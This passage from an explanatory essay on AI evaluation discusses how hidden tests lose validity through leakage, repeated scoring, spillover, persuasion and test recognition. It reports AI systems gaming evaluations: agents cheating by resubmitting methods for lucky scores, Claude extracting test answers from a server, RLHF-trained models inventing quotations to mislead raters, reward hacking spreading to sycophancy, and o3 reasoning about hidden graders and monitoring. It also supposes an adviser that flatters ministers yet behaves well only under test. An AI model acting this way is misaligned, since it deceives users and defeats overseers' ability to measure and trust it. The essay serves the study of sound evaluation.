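In another study, the choices did depend on earlier scores. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave eight tasks to AI agents, which were copies of Claude Opus that could write and run code. The tasks included classifying images, predicting income from census data and training a small language model. On each task, an agent tried up to several hundred times to improve a training program. After each attempt it saw its score on a validation set, but it never saw the examples in that set. The researchers also kept a holdout set whose scores no agent saw, and the validation and holdout scores stayed close throughout on all eight tasks.

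Bertran and colleagues then tested whether the agents' gains depended on chance features of the validation set. Another copy of Claude read the record of each search and described the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third copy built the program from that description and the training data, without the validation scores or the first agent's code. It matched the original to within 5%, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 points where the first agent had set a new record.

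For the language model, the first agent had made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. A description of 16 tokens was enough for new agents to reproduce its performance, but eight tokens were too few. With no description, new agents only matched the first agent's first attempt, so the descriptions carried information.

In a separate experiment, the agents learned only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far, which is a one-bit version of the Ladder. On all eight tasks, they did at least as well on the holdout set as agents that saw full scores. This might reassure examiners who are reluctant to hide scores that developers rely on, since the agents apparently needed to know only which ideas worked.

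The same agents overfitted badly when the researchers encouraged it. The agents could see the validation examples and were told to maximise the validation score by any means. For several tasks, the researchers also rewarded memorising by using a smaller validation set or adding wrong labels to it. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the agents' validation result was more than 10% better than their holdout result, often because they had trained on the validation examples. Since the researchers changed several things at once, this result doesn't show how much harm repeated scores can do when agents can't see the questions.

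It did give Bertran and colleagues a way to check their method. New agents given a 128-token description failed to reproduce the validation result at all 38 overfitted checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64. A failure to reproduce was about 11 times as likely when the original agent had overfitted. If a developer's score has risen suspiciously, examiners could ask for a second team to rebuild the system from a short description of what changed. That would be cheap for a small classifier but very expensive for a frontier model.

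### Why the damage was small

The worst-case attack needs sets of answers that differ, so that their lucky guesses fall on different questions. Real programs are much more alike. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet programs in pairs. On average, both programs were right or both were wrong on 85% of the photographs, compared with the 62% expected for programs with the same accuracy but unrelated mistakes. If two programs succeed on the same questions, testing both gives developers little more chance of a lucky score than testing one. Mania and colleagues calculate that, for programs fixed in advance, this similarity lets people test about four times as many on ImageNet with the same guarantee.

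Reusing a test also inflates scores less easily when each question has more possible answers. A wrong answer to a yes-or-no question reveals the right one, but a wrong label for an ImageNet photograph leaves 999 others. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that the number of scores an attacker needs for a given inflation grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. Their best attack on ImageNet inflated accuracy by only about 3 points after 5,000 scores, even with a good program to narrow down the likely labels. The number of answers can't be the whole explanation, however, because Kaggle's "Dogs vs. Cats" contest had only two answers and over a thousand submissions, yet it was not among the five with large gaps.

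Bertran and colleagues think successful strategies are simple. If a strategy fits into a short description, developers could in principle have listed every description of that length before seeing any scores. The margin for systems fixed in advance then applies, with the number of possible descriptions in place of the number of systems. The guarantee is weak because there are so many possible 32-token descriptions. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, the margin is about 6 points for 50,000 questions and 69 points for 407. Bertran and colleagues accept that this is far too cautious, since almost none of those descriptions would mean anything, but they don't yet have a better way to count the meaningful ones.

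### School exams with rewards attached

All these studies involved programs for narrow tasks, built with a few hours, months or years of effort. In American schools, thousands of people had strong reasons to raise a score. In the 1990s, Kentucky and Texas judged schools by their pupils' results on state exams, and Kentucky paid bonuses to schools that improved enough. Samples of pupils in both states also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no rewards or penalties for schools. NAEP was therefore much like a held-out proxy, and the state exams were like proxies that developers train on.

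In a 1998 RAND study, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared scores on Kentucky's state exam with the state's NAEP scores. Fourth-graders' reading scores on the state exam rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, but their NAEP scores did not rise. In mathematics, gains on the state exam were roughly four times those on NAEP.

In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000), Stephen Klein and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Results on the Texas state exam improved dramatically, and the gap between white pupils and black and Hispanic pupils shrank. On NAEP, the gap was large and growing slightly. Texas pupils' reading gains on NAEP were about the same as the national gains, but fourth-graders in Texas improved faster in mathematics, so some of the progress was real.

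Part of the difference may be that pupils had learned material that the state exams covered and NAEP didn't. But schools could also raise exam scores without seeing next year's questions, by drilling pupils on the topics and formats that kept coming up. Drilling would have raised scores on new questions from the same examiners too, so the inflation showed up only on a test with a different design.

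Drilling pupils is a different failure from the one Kaggle's private scores would reveal. A competitor who fits the quirks of the public questions loses the advantage on new questions of the same kind, while a well-drilled pupil keeps it. Drilling also passes the test that Bertran and colleagues propose, since "practise the usual formats" is a very short description. A system that got high marks from philosophers by sounding confident would pass too, because a second team could easily reproduce its score from a few words.

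### Tests with few questions and human raters

One possible reason image tests lasted so well is that the models tested on them were similar, and this probably applies to philosophical advisers too. A few companies build them, using similar methods and much the same text, so their mistakes probably overlap. A developer who tests twenty slightly different versions of one system gets far fewer than twenty independent chances to score well by luck. This protection would weaken if developers tried very different designs.

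These tests mostly lack the protection that comes from having many possible answers. Random guessing scores 40% on DTBench, which suggests its questions offer only two or three options on average. The hypothetical test with matching arguments requires yes-or-no verdicts. LMCA uses marks on a continuous scale, which Feldman and colleagues' result doesn't cover.

DTBench's small size is a more serious problem. Its 407 questions are about a twenty-fifth of the 10,000 that Roelofs and colleagues recommend. Bertran and colleagues' one-bit feedback also guarantees much less on a test that small. With 5,000 questions, 50 attempts and at most seven records, every record is probably within 4.7 points of its long-run value, but with 407 questions the same formula gives about 16 points. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe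 overfitting when the sample is small. It is about contests based on clinical trials and similar data, which organisers can't easily collect again. Expert judgments of philosophical arguments are also hard to replace.

One of the eight tasks in the study by Bertran and colleagues involved human opinions. The agents trained a program to predict which of two answers people had preferred, and their search for higher scores did not noticeably overfit the validation set. That is encouraging for tests based on people's ratings, but the set was large, with 5,000 pairs. The study also tested only whether the program could predict other ratings from the same source, not whether those ratings were right.

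Human raters also make it hard to tell whether repeated use has made a test less valid. ImageNet scores varied by 14 points depending on how readily workers had accepted a label, even though all the labels were correct. It is much less clear whether an argument is strong than whether a photograph shows a goldfish. If Cooper and colleagues wrote several hundred new critiques and a system's LMCA score fell by 10 points, they couldn't tell from that drop alone whether developers had overfitted to the old critiques or the new ones were harder.

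They could avoid this problem by setting aside a random part of the questions before anyone uses the test, as Kaggle does. Recht and colleagues wished that the makers of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had done so. For LMCA, all the critiques of one position should go into the same part, since several may depend on the same idea. Like any fresh test, the reserve would work only until someone used it for a decision, and it would share the raters' biases.

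A reserve also makes a small test smaller. If examiners divide 407 questions equally, the scores of a system that gets 80% right will typically differ by about 4 points between the two halves by chance. Inflation of 5 points could therefore easily be mistaken for chance, although it was enough to cut the likelihood ratio from 100 to 2 in the earlier example.

Examiners can reduce this problem by comparing the gap across systems. Suppose they keep an old system that was developed without using the test, and it scores 3 points higher on the reused half than on the reserve. If a new system scores 9 points higher on the reused half, about 6 of those points may be due to reuse. More of the luck cancels out when the two systems make similar mistakes. Koretz and Barron similarly compared gains, so it didn't matter whether Kentucky's exam or NAEP was harder.

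## How information about a hidden test reaches the system

Keeping some questions in reserve works only if the fourth premise is true and nothing about them leaks into the system's development. Information can leak even if no one trains on the questions. For example, a developer who hears that a system did badly on arguments about punishment has learned something about the test and can act on it.

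Leakage makes a test less valid because it mostly helps untrustworthy systems. Most trustworthy ones would have passed anyway. In MacDermott's example, where 10% of systems are good and 90% of those pass, a system that passes has a 50% chance of being good. Suppose leakage raises the share of bad systems that pass from 10% to 50%. By the same odds formula as before,

odds(good | pass) = (0.9 / 0.5) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.2

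which is a 17% chance. Even a small leak is costly. If the share of bad systems that pass rises only from 10% to 20%, the chance already falls to 33%.

### Test questions in the training data

The most direct route is through the training data, which can end up containing the questions or text that gives away the answers. This happened to SWE-bench Verified, for a while the standard test of whether AI systems can repair software. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A system reads a bug report, changes the code, and passes if the changed code satisfies automatic checks it can't see. The human programmers' original repairs are public, and many AI developers train their models on code from the same projects.

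OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for signs of exposure in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each problem over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Because GPT-5 could see the official repair, OpenAI used another model to check, for the clearest cases, that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's reference number, produced details of the repair down to the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Every model tested could reproduce the repair or the exact wording for some problems. These examples prove exposure but don't measure how much of the test each model had seen. Having seen an answer may also help a model that can't recite it.

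The audit also found flawed checks and descriptions, a fault that is easy to confuse with leakage. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, did not solve reliably, and 82 of them (59.4%) had serious flaws in the checks or the description. Many checks required a detail that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected repairs that worked. Because OpenAI chose problems that a model had trouble with, 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole test. The 82 flawed problems are 16% of the test's 500, though the unaudited problems may include more.

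Scores are especially misleading when exposure to the answers raises some systems' scores and flawed checks also penalize systems that solve the problem properly. To pass one problem, a system had to add a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from the software's release notes. It solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and a pass on problems like these is better evidence of exposure than of skill.

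Replacing a test's questions can remove exposure, but it doesn't make the grading more accurate. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of exposure. Over eight months, the best models' scores on the public part of that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. A second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, then estimated that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had checks so incomplete that a partial fix could pass.

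Philosophical tests can leak in the same way. The paper that introduced LMCA includes the argument about Aunt Dahlia and the experts' verdicts on two critiques of it, so a model trained on that paper has seen part of the answer key. Many other arguments in philosophy have well-known objections that a system could repeat without understanding them. To check for exposure, examiners could deliberately put ten plainly wrong marks in the stored answer key, as happened by accident with the coding test. They could leave those items out of the score and watch for systems that agree with the wrong marks. A system with good judgment would seldom agree, but one that had seen the key might.

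### Choosing versions by their hidden scores

Developers save many intermediate versions of a system, called checkpoints. They also try different mixtures of training data and different training environments, the simulated tasks on which a system practises. If they use scores on the hidden test to choose among any of these, the test has influenced the system they release.

Picking one of eight checkpoints passes on at most three bits of information (log₂ 8 = 3), while the answers to 407 yes-or-no questions can amount to 407 bits. But even a few bits can have a large effect if developers use them early. If they choose a training environment because it raised the hidden score, thousands of further training steps may push the system in the same direction.

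The best-known case concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied records of about two million of these contests. They found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the result they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.)

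If 27 versions are equally good and chance affects their scores independently, the best score will be about two standard errors too high on average. For systems that get 80% right on a 407-question test, that is about 4 points. The real inflation would probably be smaller because versions of one system tend to make the same mistakes, and the winner may also be somewhat better than the rest.

No one can detect this from the published score alone, because the score looks the same whether the developer tested one version or 27. Singh and colleagues therefore want the Arena to publish every result permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. For a hidden philosophy test, the examiners could log who asked for each score and what decision followed. A second test, not used in any decision, would show how much of the winner's lead was luck.

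### Researchers who respond to failures

A researcher who learns that a system failed a hidden test, works out why and changes its training can give the system much more information about the test than a choice between checkpoints does. Anthropic describes an example on its Alignment Science blog. One of its tests for misalignment places a model in ethical dilemmas. When researchers trained a model to behave well in similar dilemmas, it did better on the test but no better on held-out automated audits. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

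In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to correct ten faults in small language models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods, saw the resulting scores on public benchmarks, and tried again for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test questions, and a monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data. The benchmarks therefore resembled held-out proxies that researchers consult after every change.

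When the agents worked on only one benchmark, its score became a poor guide to how well their methods worked on others. One team worked on prompt injection, where a model follows commands hidden in the material it is reading. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 11.9% on the other. In a larger trial, three teams each used a different benchmark to make models refuse disguised harmful requests. All three raised their own scores, but their winning methods gained almost nothing on average on the benchmarks they hadn't used. Many methods made the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. On one benchmark, the methods that a separate check rejected for this reason closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those it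 accepted.

In the main experiment, the agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks, and their overall score was zero if they failed to improve on even one. The researchers kept another benchmark for each fault in files that the agents' software couldn't read. For all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. So the agents' methods were not just fitted to the visible tests, even though hundreds of scores had guided them.

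The hidden benchmarks were similar to the visible ones. Chen and colleagues chose them to test the same cause of failure in new situations, and some were other parts of benchmarks the agents were already using. Most were also public, so the agents may have read about them while searching the literature. Restricting access to the files protects the questions, but a researcher can still guess what sort of test to expect.

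For two faults, the researchers checked how well the visible scores predicted results on Petri, an audit in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and higher is worse. On deception, a method near the bottom of the agents' ranking scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7, so the agents' progress from the middle to the top brought no measurable improvement. On prompt injection, the winner scored slightly better than the middle method, 2.1 against 2.5. Only four methods were tested for each fault, which is too few to show whether the benefit stops or just comes more slowly.

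Examiners can look for this kind of leakage by recording why researchers made each change. Before training, every agent had to write down its method and reasoning, so it couldn't invent a better reason after seeing the score. The human researchers also recorded their own choices. Because they used the hidden benchmark to decide which leading method to test further, they treated it from then on as a validation set for that purpose and used Petri, which hadn't influenced the choice, as the test.

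Such records need checking. The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Anthropic says in its summary of the study that it recently learned Claude can also cheat by extracting test answers from a remote server. A rule against looking at the questions may therefore not be enough when AI systems do the research.

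### Judges who take part in training and testing

A hidden test can share its marking with training even when it shares no questions. If both use the same people, marking instructions or AI judge, the system can learn in training what that marking tends to reward and get credit for it on questions it has never seen.

One part of the study by Chen and colleagues has this weakness. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, using results from Petri audits to guide its search. Its best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the 65% comes from the same kind of audit that guided the search, so some of it may reflect what the audit's judge rewards. In the main experiment, the agents never received Petri scores.

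This could easily happen with philosophical advice. Suppose a developer trains an adviser with the automatic grader that Emery Cooper and colleagues hope to build from LMCA ratings, then tests the adviser on LMCA critiques that the grader never saw. If Cooper gives too little credit to objections based on intuition, the grader will probably learn to do the same, and so will the adviser. The adviser's marks will then agree with hers on the new critiques because it has learned her mistake, even though no test question leaked.

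Examiners could check for this by asking philosophers who had no part in the training to mark a sample of the same critiques. They could then compare how often the adviser agrees with Cooper's marks and with the new marks, before and after training. If its agreement with Cooper rises by 10 points but its agreement with the other philosophers rises by only 3, much of the improvement may come from matching Cooper's tastes. The comparison is less informative if the other philosophers trained with her or use her marking instructions.

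### Publishing the score

Developers can prepare for a test without information about particular questions if they know what kind of task it contains and have a reason to care about the score. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar conversations. Some Arena questions may have closely resembled those on the test, but practice with the same kind of conversation probably helped too.

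Published tests can also influence what a whole field works on. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, compared over 55 language models on eight tasks. Across the 70 ways to choose four of the eight, six different models came first. Whoever picks the tasks therefore partly decides which methods look promising and get further work.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, model a developer who wants a high score and knows which tasks the evaluators will use. A task here is a kind of problem, such as judging critiques. Even if every question stays secret, the developer does best by concentrating on those tasks and neglecting others that matter to society. The reusable holdout and the Ladder don't prevent this, because a developer who specialises in judging critiques will do well on new critiques too.

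One proposed remedy is to choose the task at random and keep the choice secret. Examiners of philosophical advice might test whether the adviser can judge critiques, write them, or notice what a policy paper left out. If the developer doesn't know which task will come up, it has a reason to prepare for all of them, and for any others it thinks the examiners might use. This works best when the tasks the developer expects match what matters to society. It would work less well if a small group with known interests wrote every test, because the developer could guess what they would ask.

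Testing on a single task gives a noisy result. If task scores vary with variance σ², averaging k randomly chosen tasks reduces the variance to about σ²/k when the examiners have many to choose from. But each task they use also becomes known to the developer. Truong and colleagues prove that, if the developer starts with an accurate idea of how much each task matters, the resulting loss to society is at most

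4B × m / (m + N)

where m is the number of tasks revealed so far, N is the number of tasks that matter, and B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make on any task. The loss can never exceed B anyway, so this guarantee becomes empty once m reaches a third of N. If 30 kinds of philosophical task matter and examiners use three in each round, it gives no protection from the fourth round on.

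Examiners can slow the loss by revealing fewer tasks, and can reverse it by finding out what their tests miss and adding new ones. In simulations based on 48 AI systems' answers to an existing benchmark, the loss kept growing when examiners made no corrections, but rose at first and then fell when they did. These results are theoretical and assume a developer who cares only about the score, and the simulations used no real developer's decisions. New tasks are also slow to introduce. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

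To detect specialisation, examiners need a different task that depends on the same judgment. NAEP served this purpose for Kentucky's schools. If an adviser gets much better at judging critiques but no better at noticing what a policy paper left out, it has probably specialised in the test.

### When a better score reflects learning

Suppose a team is building an adviser on ethics, and outside examiners test it on 200 arguments that the team never sees. The adviser has to say whether each argument is sound, and the pass mark is 80%. The team writes its own essays to train the adviser, and the examiners report each version's score on each topic.

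The first version gets 62% overall and does worst on duties to future people. The team rereads its essays and notices that none of them covers how a policy can change who is born, so it writes thirty more that do. The next version does better on that topic but poorly on punishment, so the team rewrites its essays on punishment. When a rewrite lowers the score, the team drops it. After six rounds the adviser gets 82% and passes.

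The training data contains no arguments from the sealed set, but the team used the scores to decide what to write about and which essays to keep. This can be reasonable, as when a teacher finds that a class can't do fractions and teaches them again. The adviser may have learned to consider who would exist under each policy, as a good adviser should, or the team may just have kept the essays that happened to help with those 200 arguments.

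The examiners can tell these apart with a fresh test. They write 200 more arguments in the same way and give them to both the first and last versions. If the scores are again about 62% and 82%, the improvement is real, at least for arguments of this kind. If the last version gets only 68%, about 6 of the 20 points reflect learning and the other 14 come from leakage. Chance could also make the gains on the two tests differ. If the two versions' answers differ on about three arguments in ten, the gains would typically differ by around 5 points, so a difference of 14 would be hard to explain by chance.

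Some learning and some leakage will usually happen together, and the learning can make up for part of the damage from the leakage. Suppose teams work like this on every candidate, and 50% of untrustworthy advisers now pass, up from 10%. If the essays have made no additional advisers trustworthy, an adviser who passes has a 17% chance of being trustworthy, as calculated above. To bring that chance back to 50%, the essays would have to raise the share of advisers who are trustworthy from 10% to about 36%.

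A fresh test can also miss bad habits. For example, most of the examiners' arguments about future people might be unsound, and the adviser might have learned to reject any argument that mentions future people. It would then do just as well on the next 200 arguments if the examiners wrote them in the same way. A different task, such as finding the best case for a policy that helps future people, might expose the habit, but probably not if the examiners have the same habit.

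## Whether training on other things can spoil a test nobody trained on

Suppose the examiners prevent every leak by keeping the questions secret, withholding scores from the developers, and using graders and marking instructions that had no part in training. An untrustworthy system may still learn to pass, because training on something else happens to teach it what the test rewards. This is the *spillover* that the fifth premise rules out.

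Leakage happens when information about a test reaches the system's developer, but spillover can happen even when the developer knows nothing about the test. Suppose a company trains its adviser to please customers, who like confident, orderly answers. A panel of philosophers that the company has never heard of likes such answers too, so it gives the adviser higher marks, and better security would not have prevented this.

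Higher marks alone don't show that the test has become less valid. If the company trains its adviser in mathematics, the adviser may get better at following arguments and deserve the philosophers' higher marks. The likelihood ratio falls only if training raises the pass rate of untrustworthy systems by a larger factor than the pass rate of trustworthy ones. Training can also raise the ratio, for instance by teaching systems to number their steps, which may make bad steps easier to see.

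### Learning to win approval

Conversational systems are trained partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which developers collect people's ratings of answers, train an automatic grader to predict those ratings, and then train the system to earn high grades. An answer can earn a high rating by being right or by seeming right. A system that gets better at seeming right will probably also convince people whose ratings the developers never collected, since people tend to be fooled by the same things.

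Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. They tried two automatic graders for this task, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and they rewarded it for passing the two simplest checks.

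They then had people judge the results. Thirty-five hired readers had three minutes for each story question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program, with higher pay for correct judgments. None of these judgments went into training, so the evaluators were in effect a held-out proxy. (The programming task is less clean, because the researchers had first studied how the students check programs and designed the reward to resemble it.)

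| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, grader trained on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, grader trained on Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. On the stories, the trained model invented more convincing quotations and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. Some of its faulty programs passed every check the students wrote on the spot, although it had never seen those checks. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

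Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that the experiment had serious faults. During training, the software cut the stories so short that in 86 to 88% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough to settle the question. The automatic graders never saw the stories. They reran the version with Arena votes, giving both the model and the grader the full story. They also used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as its reward increased, the opposite of the original result. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the human evaluations. They accept that training for approval gives systems an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the original experiment shows how strong that incentive is in normal training.

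Given this criticism, the percentages in the table are a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, but the experiment looks more like philosophy. A grader without the story can reward an argument only for how convincing it sounds, and a philosopher judging how much weight to give future people also has no source to check the answer against. The comparison is imperfect because the philosopher can at least check whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

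In a later experiment, the model did have all the evidence it needed. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of trials at London's Old Bailey. One language model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence, and a larger one played the juror. The prosecutor was rewarded almost entirely for making the juror more confident of guilt. It raised a sceptical juror's confidence from 10% to about 59% on average before training, and to about 96% after. A juror that confident on average can hardly be separating strong cases from weak ones.

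In trials kept out of training, the prosecutor's invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. It also invented more when playing a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house and a nutritionist advising a patient, roles it hadn't trained for. Honest methods, such as appeals to logic, were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, so the reward didn't favour dishonesty as such, but it didn't discourage it either. Wei and colleagues got the best compromise between persuasiveness and honesty by telling the prosecutor which methods were acceptable and penalising the others.

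That juror was an AI, and few developers reward a general adviser simply for changing minds. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports a more mixed result from an experiment with human participants. Training a model on persuasive text made it better at changing people's attitudes, by about 0.3 standard deviations. A further stage of preference training, in which the model learned which of two answers to favour, added nothing. The researchers did not preregister their plan, but the result is a reason not to assume that all preference training makes a system more persuasive.

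Leading AI systems are already skilled at persuasion, wherever that skill comes from. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. In text conversations about British policy, the debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The systems were instructed to persuade, so the experiment shows their ability but not what they do unprompted.

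The AI systems seem to have won by sheer quantity of information. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

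### Why philosophy is especially exposed

In philosophy, the test is often an expert's opinion of an argument, and arguments are written to convince. The *AI Philosophy Competition* invites essays written mainly by AI, which David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and other philosophers will judge after the deadline of 31 October 2026. The winning system might reason unusually well or write unusually persuasively, and a judge persuaded by the writing would think the reasoning had persuaded them.

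Philosophers may be much harder to mislead than the people in these experiments. Wen's readers had three minutes, and Hackenburg's participants were taking an online survey. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, which is a slight hint that knowledge helps. But those figures compare AI with human persuaders on political opinions, so they don't show how often an expert would accept a bad argument.

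Experts also use signs that were reliable when only people wrote philosophy. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes Eric Schwitzgebel, who argues that an expert's authorship is evidence that a text deserves attention, because experts choose words with a sensitivity they may not be aware of. In the comments, one reader who got stuck on passages written by Claude said they would have trusted a human author's hard passages to make sense and be worth the effort, but had no such confidence in Claude's. Careful wording used to take an expert's effort, so it was some evidence of careful thought. Language models learned to produce it through general training in writing, without anyone having to train them to impress philosophers.

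Persuasion can affect some tests more than others. In LMCA, the system only has to predict the experts' marks, so it has no chance to persuade them. The danger is greater when experts read what the system has written, as in an essay competition.

Replacing the experts with an AI judge doesn't remove the danger. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges. Adding an ordinary explanation to a wrong answer made them reject it less often, by 12.7 percentage points on average, about the same as adding deliberate persuasion (12.5 points). Of the answers the judges had called "definitely incorrect" when shown alone, they accepted 36 to 39% with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when the added text didn't support the answer. So training a system only to explain itself clearly could also raise its marks for wrong answers.

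Examiners could limit the length of essays, since much of the persuasion seems to come from quantity. They could also ask the panel to mark the essays again some months later. In Hackenburg's experiments, AI's effect on people's views fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Part of that drop may come from people forgetting good reasons, so the second mark would not necessarily be better.

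### Habits that carry over

A system can also learn a more general habit, such as looking for what a grader rewards and supplying it with as little effort as possible. If it has learned this from the proxies that developers train on, it may do the same on held-out proxies, even those that have little in common with the ones used in training.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes training a model to exploit faults in the reward for one kind of task and then testing it on others. Training it to game coding tasks also raised its rate of *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing had rewarded it for sycophancy. Training it on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming coding tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%.

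The researchers also trained a detector for each habit and tested it on the others. Each test paired an answer that exploited a fault with one that didn't, and the detector had to pick out the exploit. A detector trained on sycophancy was right about three times in four when tested on padded answers, and vice versa. When either the training or the test involved code, detectors were right only 55 to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A habit can therefore spread to a new kind of task where a detector trained on the old kind barely works.

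A model may also need skill to carry a habit over to a new task. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat on one coding task also cheated on two other sets of programming problems. They cheated less often on the harder set, probably because cheating there was also harder. A more capable model might not have that difficulty.

These results come from coding and flattery, and a philosophical adviser might not pick up the same habits. If it did learn to supply whatever a grader seems to want, it could do well with a panel that visibly favours answers mentioning both sides. It would gain less on a long consistency test where separate copies answer related questions, because no copy could see which answer would match the others.

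Good habits can also carry over, as the improvements in Chen and colleagues' study did. Developers would see a higher score on a held-out proxy in either case.

### Recognising a test

Training can also make a system better at recognising that it is taking a test. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), based on work with the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports this effect in the o3 model during a stretch of capabilities training, before any safety training. On a set of alignment tests, the share of cases in which o3 wrote in its reasoning that it might be taking such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training had included no tasks like those in the tests.

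On capability tests, o3's reasoning never mentioned alignment testing. But on both kinds of test, its reasoning increasingly covered how someone might be grading or monitoring it, which OpenAI calls *metagaming*. One example was whether hidden checks would run after it submitted its work. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because on one test the share of answers with metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

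A model that thinks about grading doesn't necessarily behave well. On many of the alignment tests, o3 misbehaved at least as often as before, and it sometimes guessed wrongly what the test rewarded. After later training, both metagaming and misconduct almost disappeared from one test. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had started behaving well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about grading.

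*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator has already declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. The paper also found that every model examined represents tests and real use differently somewhere in its internal activity, so a model that never mentions a test may still be able to recognise one.

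If an adviser recognises a philosophy test that measures only how well it can reason, little harm is done, since it may simply try its hardest. Recognition can do more harm when the test measures whether the adviser will tell a minister that a favourite policy rests on a bad argument. An adviser that normally flatters ministers could recognise the test and give the unwelcome answer only during the test.

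In the earlier example, 80% of trustworthy systems and 20% of untrustworthy ones pass. Suppose one in five untrustworthy systems recognises the test, and 80% of the systems that recognise it pass. The pass rate for untrustworthy systems rises to 32%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2.5. If all of them recognise it, the ratio is 1.

To check whether the adviser behaves differently when it recognises a test, examiners could give it the same bad argument twice, once as an exam question and once inside a long request for help with a budget speech. If it objects only in the exam, it may have recognised the test, or it may have missed the argument among everything else in the request. To tell which, the examiners should also put an equally easy-to-miss factual mistake in the request and see whether the adviser catches it.

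### Measuring whether proxies are independent

Developers can measure whether training on one proxy has damaged another if they have enough cases whose quality they already know.

1. They collect good and bad arguments from the system and record how many of each the held-out proxy passes.
2. They train one copy of the system on a different proxy, and a second copy for just as long without it.
3. They collect new good and bad arguments from both copies and record again how many the held-out proxy passes.
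4. They compare the likelihood ratios. The second copy shows how much would have changed anyway.

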